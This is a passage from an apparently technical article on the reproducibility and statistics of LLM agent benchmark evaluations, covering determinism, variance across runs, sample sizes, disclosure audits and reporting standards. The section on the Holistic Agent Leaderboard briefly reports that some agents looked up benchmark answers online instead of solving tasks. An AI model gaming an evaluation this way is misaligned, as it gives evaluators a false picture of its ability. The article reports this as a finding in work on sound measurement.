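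An earlier version of vLLM's *Batch Invariance* page listed NVIDIA's H100 or a newer processor as a requirement. The current version also lists the older A100 generation and some AMD and Intel hardware, but still describes the feature as a beta. The tested models include Qwen3 models up to 8B, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the Llama 3.1 and 3.2 series and a Gemma 2 model, but not Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 or Qwen3-32B. According to the page, other models may also work.

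The main drawback of deterministic inference is that it is slower. In Thinking Machines Lab's test with Qwen3-8B, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 seconds with the faster of its two deterministic versions. Xin and colleagues found that the deterministic modes in vLLM and SGLang took about 1.6 to 10 times as long per token as the standard settings on Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Their system, Detent, took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long when they tuned it for each load. It keeps the fast kernels but stops the batch from affecting which of them the server uses.

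Another method, LLM-42, generates text quickly, checks it against a deterministic calculation and redoes any part that doesn't match. This saves time when only a few requests need to be repeatable. *CoRun* (2026) found that LLM-42 was slower than batch-invariant kernels when every request had to be repeatable, as in an evaluation.

Hosted runs are still not repeatable, because only the provider can turn the feature on and customers cannot require it to. The guarantee also applies only to one fixed combination of hardware, software and settings, so it no longer holds if the provider upgrades vLLM or sends the next request to a different type of processor. Cooper and colleagues developed kernels that give identical results on three types of NVIDIA processor, but the provider would have to install them, and they cover only part of the model's calculations. Qwen3-4B still produced different text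 on one problem when using them.

Repeatability also doesn't make a score more accurate. If a deterministic agent solves 26.4% of the tasks but would average 23.9% under tiny changes in rounding, it will still score 26.4% every time. Ten identical runs would hide the uncertainty instead of reducing it. Deterministic inference is most useful for finding bugs and for checking that someone has rerun exactly the same system.

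### How the environment adds variation

Even a deterministic model will behave differently if its tools return different text. If a test log reports a running time of 0.48 seconds in one run and 0.52 in the next, the model generates every later token from a slightly different context. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, list further causes, including slow or rate-limited services, retries, timeouts and inexact scoring rules. In their tests, they counted any query that took longer than 120 seconds as wrong, so a slow server could lower a model's accuracy.

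Differences in the prompt can be mistaken for hardware effects. Llama 3.2's template includes the date, and Cooper and colleagues found that running tests on different days could make up to 37.6% of problems appear to diverge between processors. They fixed the date for their reported tests.

### The spread across ten runs

In the twelve combinations that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, the best and worst of ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The table gives the standard deviation of the score, in percentage points.

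| Model | nano-agent, recommended | nano-agent, 0 | R2E-Gym, recommended | R2E-Gym, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.7 |

Temperature 0 didn't reduce the spread in any of the six pairs, and in four of them the spread was larger. A standard deviation estimated from ten runs has an error of about a quarter, so these increases could be due to chance. But the results don't support the common practice of running an agent once at temperature 0 and treating the score as exact.

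Temperature 0 delays the point at which two runs diverge. For Qwen3-32B in nano-agent, the median position of the first different token moved from 9 to 32, and for DeepSWE-preview from 5 to 56. These positions are still within the first 1% of the run, so the differences can grow over nearly the whole task.

One of the tasks asks the agent to add an iteration method to Django's Paginator class, which splits long lists into pages. Bjarnason and colleagues compared two runs of Qwen3-32B on this task at temperature 0. The model's reasoning was identical for the first 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" in one run and "Let me check the Django source code" in the other.

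In the first run, the agent guessed which file contained the class and searched only that file. The guess was right, but the agent failed the task because it inserted the new method in the wrong place and broke the file's syntax. In the second run, it searched the whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task. The different phrase led to a different search, but it may not be the only cause of the different outcomes, because the runs could also have diverged at many later points.

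### Which differences affect success

Many differences between runs are harmless. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models ten times each on 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender. This produced 1,140 records of tool calls. The simulated tools always gave the same output for the same input, so only the models could cause variation.

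Yagubyan measured how similar the order of tool calls was in each pair of runs. The score is 1 − e/n, where e is the number of edits needed to turn one sequence into the other and n is the length of the longer sequence. If one run searches, looks up a contact and books a meeting, while another skips the lookup, the score is 1 − 1/3 = 0.67. The average score was 0.87 for tool order and 0.69 on a similar measure of the tools' arguments.

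Models succeeded 90.2% of the time on tasks where they used tools in a consistent order across runs, compared with 61.2% on tasks where the order was less consistent. Differences in arguments had no clear relationship with success, probably because many of them, such as "Alice" and "alice", meant the same thing. An easy task would make an agent both more consistent and more successful, so these results don't show that consistency causes success.

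Llama 3.3 70B was the least consistent model, with a score of 0.71 for tool order. It averaged 3.3 different tool sequences per task, while the others averaged between 1.6 and 2.2. This suggests Llama 3.3 baselines need more repeated runs than commercial models do. However, Yagubyan ran every model at temperature 1.0, above Llama's default of 0.6, and used only one provider's copy of Llama. The gap might be smaller at the default temperature.

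Yagubyan also found that 60% of first differences between runs occurred in the first two steps and recommends monitoring those steps. However, easy tasks took 1.9 tool calls on average and hard ones 3.0, so the first two steps made up most of a typical run. This makes the 60% figure less informative.

### pass@k and pass^k

Repeated runs also show how often an agent solves the same task. pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If an agent attempts a task m times and succeeds c times, the estimates are:

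pass@k = average over tasks of 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(m, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If an agent solves a task in 4 of 10 runs, there are 45 ways to choose two of the runs. In 15 of them both runs failed, and in 6 both succeeded. For this task, pass@2 is therefore 1 − 15/45 = 67%, pass^2 is 6/45 = 13%, and pass@1 is 40%.

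DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks per attempt in R2E-Gym at its recommended temperature. It solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts (pass@5) and 15.5% in all five (pass^5). If every task had a 34.4% chance of success on each attempt, pass@5 would have been 88% and pass^5 about 0.5%. The actual figures are much closer together because the agent solves some tasks almost every time and others almost never.

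A company whose agent issues refunds without supervision needs a high pass^k, because customers will notice if the agent handles the same request correctly only half the time. A high pass@k is useful if something, such as a reliable set of tests, can pick out the successful attempt. Comparing a new agent's pass@5 with a baseline's pass@1 is unfair, since DeepSWE-preview's pass@5 is 18.5 points higher than its own pass@1.

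### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose two agents are equally good and each agent's score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the median in the study by Bjarnason and colleagues. If a researcher runs each agent once, the scores will differ by more than 2 points about a third of the time. The number of runs per agent needed to detect a real difference is:

n = 2(z_a + z_b)² s² / d²

In this formula, s is the standard deviation between runs and d is the difference to detect. The value of z_a depends on how often the researcher is willing to report a difference that doesn't exist, and is 1.96 for the usual 5%. The value of z_b depends on the desired chance of detecting a real difference, and is 0.84 for 80%. The formula includes a factor of 2 because both agents' scores vary.

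For a standard deviation of 1.5 points and a difference of 2 points:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1.5² / 2² = 8.8

This rounds up to 9 runs per agent. Halving the difference to detect multiplies the number of runs by four, so a one-point gain needs 36. Turning the formula around gives the smallest difference that a given number of runs can reliably detect:

| Runs per agent | Smallest difference |
|---|---|
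| 1 | 5.9 points |
| 2 | 4.2 points |
| 3 | 3.4 points |
| 5 | 2.7 points |
| 9 | 2.0 points |
| 36 | 1.0 point |

The number of runs needed depends heavily on the standard deviation. Detecting a two-point difference takes 2 runs if the standard deviation is 0.7 points and 13 if it is 1.8, the lowest and highest values that Bjarnason and colleagues observed. The formula assumes the standard deviation is known, so a team that estimates it from a few of its own runs needs slightly more.

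### Run-to-run error and the limited number of tasks

The formula covers only variation between runs on the same tasks. A claim about bug fixing in general has another source of error, because a different set of 500 bugs would have produced a different score. If N tasks are a random sample and an agent solves a share p of them in one run, the standard error is:

√(p(1 − p) / N)

At a score of 24% on 500 tasks, this is 1.9 points. The figure already includes the variation between runs. Mustahsan and colleagues separate the two parts with this formula:

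variance of the average score = between-task variance / N + within-task variance / (N × T)

The between-task variance reflects how much tasks differ in difficulty, the within-task variance reflects how inconsistent the agent is on a given task, and T is the number of runs. For Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym, run-to-run variation contributes 1.4 points and the choice of tasks about 1.3, which combine as squares to give the total of 1.9. Ten runs would cut the run-to-run part to 0.4 points, but the total would fall only to about 1.4, because repeating runs doesn't add new tasks.

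Mustahsan and colleagues also give a simpler formula that divides by the total number of attempts, which would put the error after ten runs at 0.6 points. This is too low for a claim about new tasks, because ten attempts at the same bug provide less information about other bugs than one attempt at each of ten bugs.

A claim that a new agent beats Qwen3-32B on SWE-bench Verified needs to account only for run-to-run error, because the benchmark's tasks are fixed. A broader claim that the agent is better at fixing software also needs to include the error from the choice of tasks. Even then, the estimated uncertainty would be too low, because the tasks come from only 12 Python projects and are not a random sample of software bugs.

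When the budget is limited, running more tasks once supports a general claim better than running fewer tasks repeatedly. In an example by Mustahsan and colleagues, 100 tasks with four runs each gave a standard error 68% lower than 10 tasks with 40 runs each. Repeating runs is a better use of the budget only when the benchmark has no more tasks to add.

### The intraclass correlation

Mustahsan and colleagues propose that papers also report the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of the total variance that comes from differences between tasks:

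ICC = between-task variance / (between-task variance + within-task variance)

Two agents can both average 50% and still differ in how consistent they are between runs. An agent that always solves the same half of the tasks has an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) of 1, while an agent with a 50% chance of solving each task has an ICC of 0.

Mustahsan and colleagues ran most models 64 times per question on samples from GAIA and FRAMES, a set of questions that require combining several documents. Qwen3-235B-A22B had an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) of 0.74 on GAIA and 0.62 on FRAMES. The figures for Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym imply an ICC of about 0.46, which the team would class as poor reliability.

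Requiring the intraclass correlation (ICC) to rise before trusting an accuracy gain is too strict. On FRAMES, accuracy rose from 63.5% for GPT-4o with web search to 77.3% for GPT-5 with web search, while the ICC fell from 0.74 to 0.50. Most of this fall occurred because the questions differed less in difficulty for GPT-5, so it is weak evidence about whether the gain was real. Reporting the within-task variance avoids this problem and gives other teams the number they need to plan their own runs.

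### Comparing agents on the same tasks

A comparison between two agents is more precise when both attempt the same tasks and evaluators match their results task by task. Some tasks are hard for almost every agent, and matching removes much of the error that this shared difficulty would add.

Suppose a new agent and a baseline each attempt 500 tasks once:

| | Baseline solves it | Baseline fails |
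|---|---|---|
| New agent solves it | 90 | 45 |
| New agent fails | 25 | 340 |

The new agent scores 27% and the baseline 23%. If the scores are treated as coming from unrelated sets of tasks, the standard error of the four-point difference is 2.7 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. Matching the results by task reduces it to 1.7 points.

McNemar's test, which Mustahsan and colleagues recommend, uses only the 70 tasks on which the agents disagree. If the agents were equally good, each would win about half of them. The test statistic is (|45 − 25| − 1)² / (45 + 25) = 5.2, above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. With several runs per agent, a team can average the results for each task and use a paired bootstrap instead. The bootstrap repeatedly draws 500 tasks at random from the list, allowing repeats, and recalculates the difference between the agents each time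 to see how much it varies.

Matching results by task requires the baseline's result on every task, so a team that copies only an average score for Qwen3-32B from an earlier paper can't match them.

### Whether repeated runs cost too much

The usual objection to running every agent nine times is the expense. Bjarnason and colleagues used about 3,500 processor-hours on A100s for their 80 local runs, or roughly 44 per run. At that rate, nine runs each of a new agent and a baseline of similar size would take about 790 processor-hours, or four days on a server with eight A100s. Many university groups can afford this, but not all, and agents that use larger models or commercial APIs may cost far more.

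Bjarnason and colleagues acknowledge the burden on academic groups but argue that decisions based on noise cost more in the long run. This is a good reason for the field to pay for repeated runs, but it doesn't help a group that lacks the money. That group can still limit its claims to what its runs support. Two runs per agent are enough to detect a five-point gain, and a ten-point gain may be clear from one. A team that can afford only one run per agent and finds a two-point gain can still publish the result, but one run isn't enough to call it an improvement.

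## What it takes to reproduce an agent evaluation

Repeated runs on one team's system show how much a score varies there, but not whether another team can get the same result. That depends on what counts as the same result.

### Three levels of reproducibility

The strictest standard is an exact rerun, in which every token, tool call and outcome matches the original. Score reproduction requires only that the new score match the old one within its margin of error. Conclusion replication means reaching the same finding with a fresh set-up, such as a different scaffold or new tasks.

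An exact rerun is difficult even without a model in the loop. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, used saved records of 71 failed runs on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated apps such as Spotify and Gmail. A GPT-4o agent had written the original code. Liu and Lu executed the same code in a fresh copy of AppWorld and counted how many runs matched the record:

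| What had to match | Documented settings | Random generator reset before each step |
|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database changes and verdict | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 |
| Database changes and verdict | 66 of 71 | 70 of 71 |
| Verdict only | 70 of 71 | 70 of 71 |

The documented settings included a random seed, but 29 runs still failed the strictest check. In 25 of them, the printed login tokens had different expiry times. This didn't affect the verdict on the replayed code, but a live agent reads the printed text and could react to the difference. The matching verdicts are fairly weak evidence, because all 71 original runs had failed and the replays only had to fail in the same way.

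Even the strictest check missed some differences. In one case, two reconstructions passed every test, but the same password-reset request then changed their databases differently because their random number generators had reached different points.

Bjarnason and colleagues measured an average score of 23.9% for Qwen3-32B over ten runs in R2E-Gym, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points between runs. If a second team ran an equivalent set-up ten times, the two averages should differ by less than about 1.2 points in 95% of cases (1.96 × 1.4 × √(2/10)). An average of 24.5% would therefore reproduce the score, while 20% would suggest that something in the set-up had changed.

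A conclusion can replicate even when the scores don't. At the recommended temperatures, Qwen3-32B and its fine-tuned version, DeepSWE-preview, both scored lower in the nano-agent scaffold than in R2E-Gym. DeepSWE-preview scored higher than Qwen3-32B in both scaffolds, so both tests supported the finding that the extra training helped. The same researchers ran both tests, so an independent team's result would be stronger evidence.

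Some teams release enough material to check their results without running a model. *OptionWorld* (2026), a benchmark for AI personal assistants, lets others rebuild its tables from saved scores and replay 144 recorded action histories in its simulator. These checks can reveal a scoring mistake, but they can't show whether the model would take the same actions again.

### The argument from open weights

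A common argument for using open-weight models as baselines goes like this:

1. The weights are fixed.
2. Everything else that affects the score can be recorded and fixed.
3. The same set-up gives the same result.
4. Therefore, the baseline is reproducible.

A team can fix the weights by downloading them and recording the commit hash, not just the model name. *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (Luo and Peng, 2026) used downloaded copies of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models, but its saved settings don't include the exact revision of every model, so it warns against claiming that a rerun uses identical weights just because the names match.

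A hosted model's weights may change during a study. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) found in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that some providers swap the weights behind an endpoint without notice. They also found that OpenRouter could by default serve different quantised versions under one name.

An agent evaluation may also depend on more than one model. A test such as τ²-bench needs a language model to play the customer, and many safety tests use another as the judge. If either is a closed model, the evaluation can change even when the agent's weights stay the same.

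A team can keep most of the rest of the set-up constant if it runs everything on its own machines and the agent works in a sealed environment. It can't if the agent uses live websites, as in the web-browsing benchmark Online Mind2Web, or if the provider adds private software, as Moonshot does for Kimi K2's tool calls. AppWorld's random generator also shows that evaluators may not know which parts of the system they need to record.

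Small details that a paper leaves out can change a score substantially. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) cites a case in which the same LLaMA-65B weights scored 63.7 on MMLU with one team's evaluation code and 48.8 with another's. The 14.9-point gap came from different prompt templates and ways of extracting the answer. Neither team published the prompts and outputs that others would need to recalculate the score. An agent evaluation has many more parts that could differ than a multiple-choice test like MMLU.

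The same set-up doesn't always give the same result, because agent runs vary even at temperature 0 and deterministic inference doesn't control what the tools return. Averages over several runs are much more consistent.

With downloaded weights, a complete record and enough runs, another team should be able to reproduce a baseline's score. An exact rerun still may not be possible, and reproducing the score doesn't show that a conclusion will replicate. For example, a new agent could beat Gemma 3 27B by the same margin every time and still lose to Qwen3-32B.

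Open weights are still an advantage, because outsiders have no way to keep a closed model's weights unchanged. In the short term, though, a dated version of a commercial model on one company's servers may be easier to test consistently than an open-weight model whose requests go to several providers. Open weights help most when researchers run the model themselves or when the hosted version disappears.

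### What benchmark papers disclose

Papers often leave out much of an evaluation's set-up, even when it can be recorded. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) began the audit reported in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* after finding two SWE-bench Verified scores about ten points apart for what was supposedly the same model. After an afternoon of reading, they still couldn't tell which score to cite.

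They audited eight papers that introduced agent benchmarks, including SWE-bench, GAIA and WebArena, and four that introduced static benchmarks, such as MMLU. Each paper and its code repository received 0, 0.5 or 1 in five fields, for absent, partial or full disclosure:

| Field | Main requirement for full marks | Agent papers, mean | Static papers, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark identity | Exact version, task list and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
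| Scaffold and environment | Scaffold version, tools, limits and environment digest | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| Inference settings | Sampling method and attempts per task | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | Tokens, money or running time | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Failures | Counts by category, linked to tasks | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Overall | | 0.38 | 0.66 |

None of the agent papers disclosed what it cost to run the models. None gave a digest for the environment image, which is a packaged copy of the operating system, libraries and files that the agent works with. A digest, like a commit hash, always identifies the same contents. Several papers instead gave a tag such as "latest", which the maintainers can move to a different image at any time.

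Cost and scaffolds don't explain the whole gap between the two groups. In the other three fields, the agent papers average 0.48 and the static papers 0.71.

One person did all the scoring in a single pass, and some decisions were close. AgentBench, for example, received full marks for inference settings without giving a seed, an inference engine or a date. The cost scores also look inconsistent. MBPP, a static programming benchmark, received full marks for reporting the resources used in training, while SWE-bench received 0 despite reporting its training time. Giving MBPP 0 as well would lower the static papers' overall mean to 0.59.

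The sample is also small, and all eight agent papers came out before Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3, so the audit doesn't show how well current papers describe these baselines. It also measures only what papers disclose, and a careful team may have left out details that the audit looked for.

Evaluation software has a similar problem. Masters and colleagues checked 50 popular repositories for running or training agents and found none that reported the number of failed, crashed or skipped runs next to the main score. Most dropped these runs without showing a count, and others counted them as ordinary failures or recorded them only in a log. A team using this software may not know how many runs its score leaves out.

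### Hosted models that disappear

A complete record of a hosted model is much less useful once the provider retires the model. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) audited his own study of eight open-weight models, all accessed through one commercial service. In that study, he had each model list the parts of a prompt, such as rules and conditions, and measured how much the lists from repeated requests overlapped. An overlap of 1 means the lists contained the same items.

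He finished the measurements on 11 June 2026 and checked the models again on 17 August. The provider had retired four of the eight on 15 July:

| Model | Prompts | Average overlap | Kept its rank after resampling | Status on 17 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.1 | 3 | 0.96 | 68% | Retired |
| Gemma 3 12B | 22 | 0.94 | 68% | Retired |
| Mistral Large 3 675B | 19 | 0.80 | 48% | Available |
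| Ministral 3 8B | 19 | 0.77 | 27% | Retired |
| gpt-oss-20b | 20 | 0.76 | 47% | Available |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 6 | 0.70 | 48% | Available |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 20 | 0.58 | 86% | Retired |
| gpt-oss-120b | 18 | 0.39 | 99% | Available |

Sarkar tested the ranking with a bootstrap, ranking the models again on each random draw of prompts. Only the bottom two places were stable. The top two models each kept their place in 68% of the draws, which isn't surprising since the leader had results for only three prompts.

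The result also depended on how he combined the data. He had tested some prompts in more than one session and had to choose which results to keep. He preferred the sessions with larger time budgets and found perfect agreement between repeated requests in 27.6% of model-prompt pairs. Preferring the earliest results would have lowered this to 20.5%.

The models read the structure of prompts without using tools or taking actions, so the low overlap scores can't be applied to agent benchmarks. A ranking based on 500 tasks should also be more reliable than one based on about 20 prompts. The retirements are more relevant, because an agent study that used the same endpoints would have lost access to the same models.

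### What downloaded weights can rescue

Anyone can still download the weights of Gemma 3 12B and rerun Sarkar's prompts. Sarkar writes that neither he nor a reviewer can query the model any more, but this is true only of the hosted copy. At 16 bits the weights take up about 24 GB, so many research groups have the hardware to run them. A retired model with hundreds of billions of parameters is harder to run again. DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion, needs around 670 GB for its weights even at 8 bits.

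Downloaded weights also let researchers run new tests on an old baseline, for instance in a new scaffold. But they don't recreate the hosted system that produced the original score. Sarkar could not verify which weights the service was running. If a local copy of Gemma 3 12B gave different results, the cause could be the service's number format, template or software, or an error in the original study.

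He had earlier reported that models from DeepSeek and Zhipu were inaccessible, but later realised that his own software cut off any request after 60 seconds. A model that reasons at length can exceed this limit, although only one of the 11 models he tested later did so. He withdrew the finding, but he couldn't confirm why the models had seemed inaccessible because the provider had retired them.

Having a model's weights isn't enough to reproduce an agent evaluation, because the environment and the models used for comparison can change or become unavailable. A benchmark may depend on a website that has changed, and if a paper compares Qwen3-32B with a closed model, researchers can rerun only the Qwen3-32B half after the company retires the closed model.

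Sarkar had kept 293 raw outputs, so he could recalculate many of his results without querying any model. Masters and colleagues also worked from saved data. Using results from MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning tasks, they found that the pass rate was 34.2% under one definition of success and 13.3% under another. In records from a tool-safety study, they found that 20.6% of responses certified as safe included forbidden tool calls.

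Saved outputs let others check the scoring and study what the agent did, and weights let them see what it does under new conditions, so neither kind of release replaces the other.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Running many agents through the same software can make scores easier to reproduce. Kapoor and colleagues built the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) to do this. A scaffold only has to provide a function that takes a task and returns a response. HAL then runs the tasks in parallel on separate machines, records every model call and calculates the cost.

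"Holistic Agent Leaderboard" tested nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000, or roughly $1.84 each. Before this, only two of the nine benchmarks had results for at least four of the models in the same scaffold.

Kapoor and colleagues released all the logs, and reading them revealed problems that were not visible in the scores. Some agents had looked up the benchmark's answers online instead of solving the task. A scaffold in the official τ-bench repository contained examples from the benchmark, so the team discarded all its results from that scaffold, although it had already paid for the runs.

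HAL has no scores for Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 or Qwen3. The only open-weight models in the study were DeepSeek V3 and R1, accessed through hosted services. A team could run Qwen3-32B through the same software, but its score would still depend on the choice of scaffold. HAL's general-purpose scaffold did worse than a specialised one in 11 of 12 comparisons on a small version of SWE-bench Verified, so a standard set-up can be easy to reproduce and still understate what a model can do.

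### Reporting standards

Official guidance is also beginning to cover reproducibility. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary practices for automated benchmarks. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft applies to both language models and agents and covers choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. NIST's report on statistical uncertainty, AI 800-3, analyses 22 models on three benchmarks, none of which tests agents.

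The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, gives more specific advice in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It tells evaluators to keep full logs and record the model version, provider, code commit and all settings. It also warns that evaluators who host models themselves are at particular risk of running a degraded copy, and suggests comparing a small sample of results with the developer's published scores.

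That check would help a team catch a badly configured Gemma 3 or Qwen3 before a long evaluation. The document formally excludes agent evaluations but says its practices apply to many of them. It doesn't say which practices matter most for a team that can't follow them all.

Other projects focus on the format of the results. In February 2026, the EvalEval Coalition launched Every Eval Ever, a shared format and public collection of evaluation results (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, *Every Eval Ever*, 2026). According to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*, each record has four parts: who produced the result, which model they tested and how they accessed it, the generation settings, and how to interpret the score. Tools automatically convert results from three popular evaluation programs to this format.

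The format allows contributors to leave fields blank. This makes it easier to collect old results, but a record can follow the format and still lack the details needed to reproduce a score.

Masters and colleagues propose a more demanding standard for agents, which they call a rollout card. It contains the full record of every attempt, the rule used to score them, and a list of anything the rule excluded. If a team can't publish some of the data, for example for privacy reasons, it has to state on the card what is missing and why.

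### A record for one Qwen3-32B evaluation

Moghadasi and Ghaderi provide a template that a scaffold can fill in after each run. It covers most of the set-up but lacks five fields that an open-weight baseline needs: the weights' revision, the chat template, the number format, the tool-call parser and the thinking setting.

The record below adds them for a hypothetical evaluation of Qwen3-32B on SWE-bench Verified. The values are examples, and `<hash>` and `<link>` are placeholders for details a team would copy from its own files. The last three columns show which items another team would need for each level of reproducibility.

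| Item | Example | Exact rerun | Score reproduction | Conclusion replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Qwen/Qwen3-32B, commit `<hash>` | Yes | Yes | Model and release only |
| Chat template | Official file from the same commit, unchanged | Yes | Yes | No |
| Precision | BF16 for weights and cache | Yes | Yes | Helps |
| Inference engine | vLLM 0.23.0, batch-invariant mode off | Yes | Yes | No |
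| Tool-call parser | "hermes", from the same vLLM version | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hardware | Two 80 GB A100s sharing the weights; up to four tasks at once; driver version | Yes | Helps | No |
| Sampling | Temperature 0.6, top-p 0.95, top-k 20; seeds 1 to 10 | Yes | Yes, except seeds | Helps |
| Thinking | On; scaffold returns earlier reasoning to the template | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Limits | 65,536-token context, using Qwen's extension method; 500 tool calls | Yes | Yes | Helps |
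| Scaffold | nano-agent, commit `<hash>`, including prompts and tool descriptions | Yes | Yes | General design only |
| Environment | One image digest per task, `<hash>` | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tasks and grader | All 500 tasks; dataset and grader commits `<hash>` | Yes | Yes | Type of task and scoring rule |
| Runs | Ten; mean, standard deviation and result for each task; crashes listed and counted as failures | No | Yes | Yes |
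| Date | 16–25 November 2026 | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Cost | About 440 A100-hours; input, cached input and output tokens | No | Helps | Yes, for claims about efficiency |
| Trajectories | All prompts, raw replies, tool results and final changes, `<link>` | Yes, to check the match | Helps | Helps |

The example gives enough detail to reproduce the score, but a rerun is unlikely to produce identical outputs because batch-invariant mode is off. The estimate of 440 processor-hours assumes about 44 per run, the average for the local runs by Bjarnason and colleagues.

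Replicating a conclusion requires fewer technical details, but the paper has to state its claim precisely. "Our agent beats Qwen3-32B" could be a claim about one scaffold, coding tasks in general, or any task at the same cost. Another team can't design a fair test without knowing which claim is meant.

Luo and Peng's appendix comes close to this standard. They studied whether an agent's score rises when it comes across the correct answer during a task. They give exact versions of Python, vLLM and other software, along with the processor, number format, context window, sampling temperature, step limit and full agent prompt. They also report how often the software failed to parse a reply, which was 33 times in 1,620 attempts in the main test with Llama 3.1 8B.

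Luo and Peng's agents searched a fixed set of documents on the same machine, so the missing image digest matters less than it would for SWE-bench. Their appendix gives no financial cost or run dates, and its error margins reflect the choice of questions, not variation between repeated runs. The missing model revisions are the most serious gap. Luo and Peng used the chat template that came with each model, so without the commit hash another team can't be certain of having the same weights or template.
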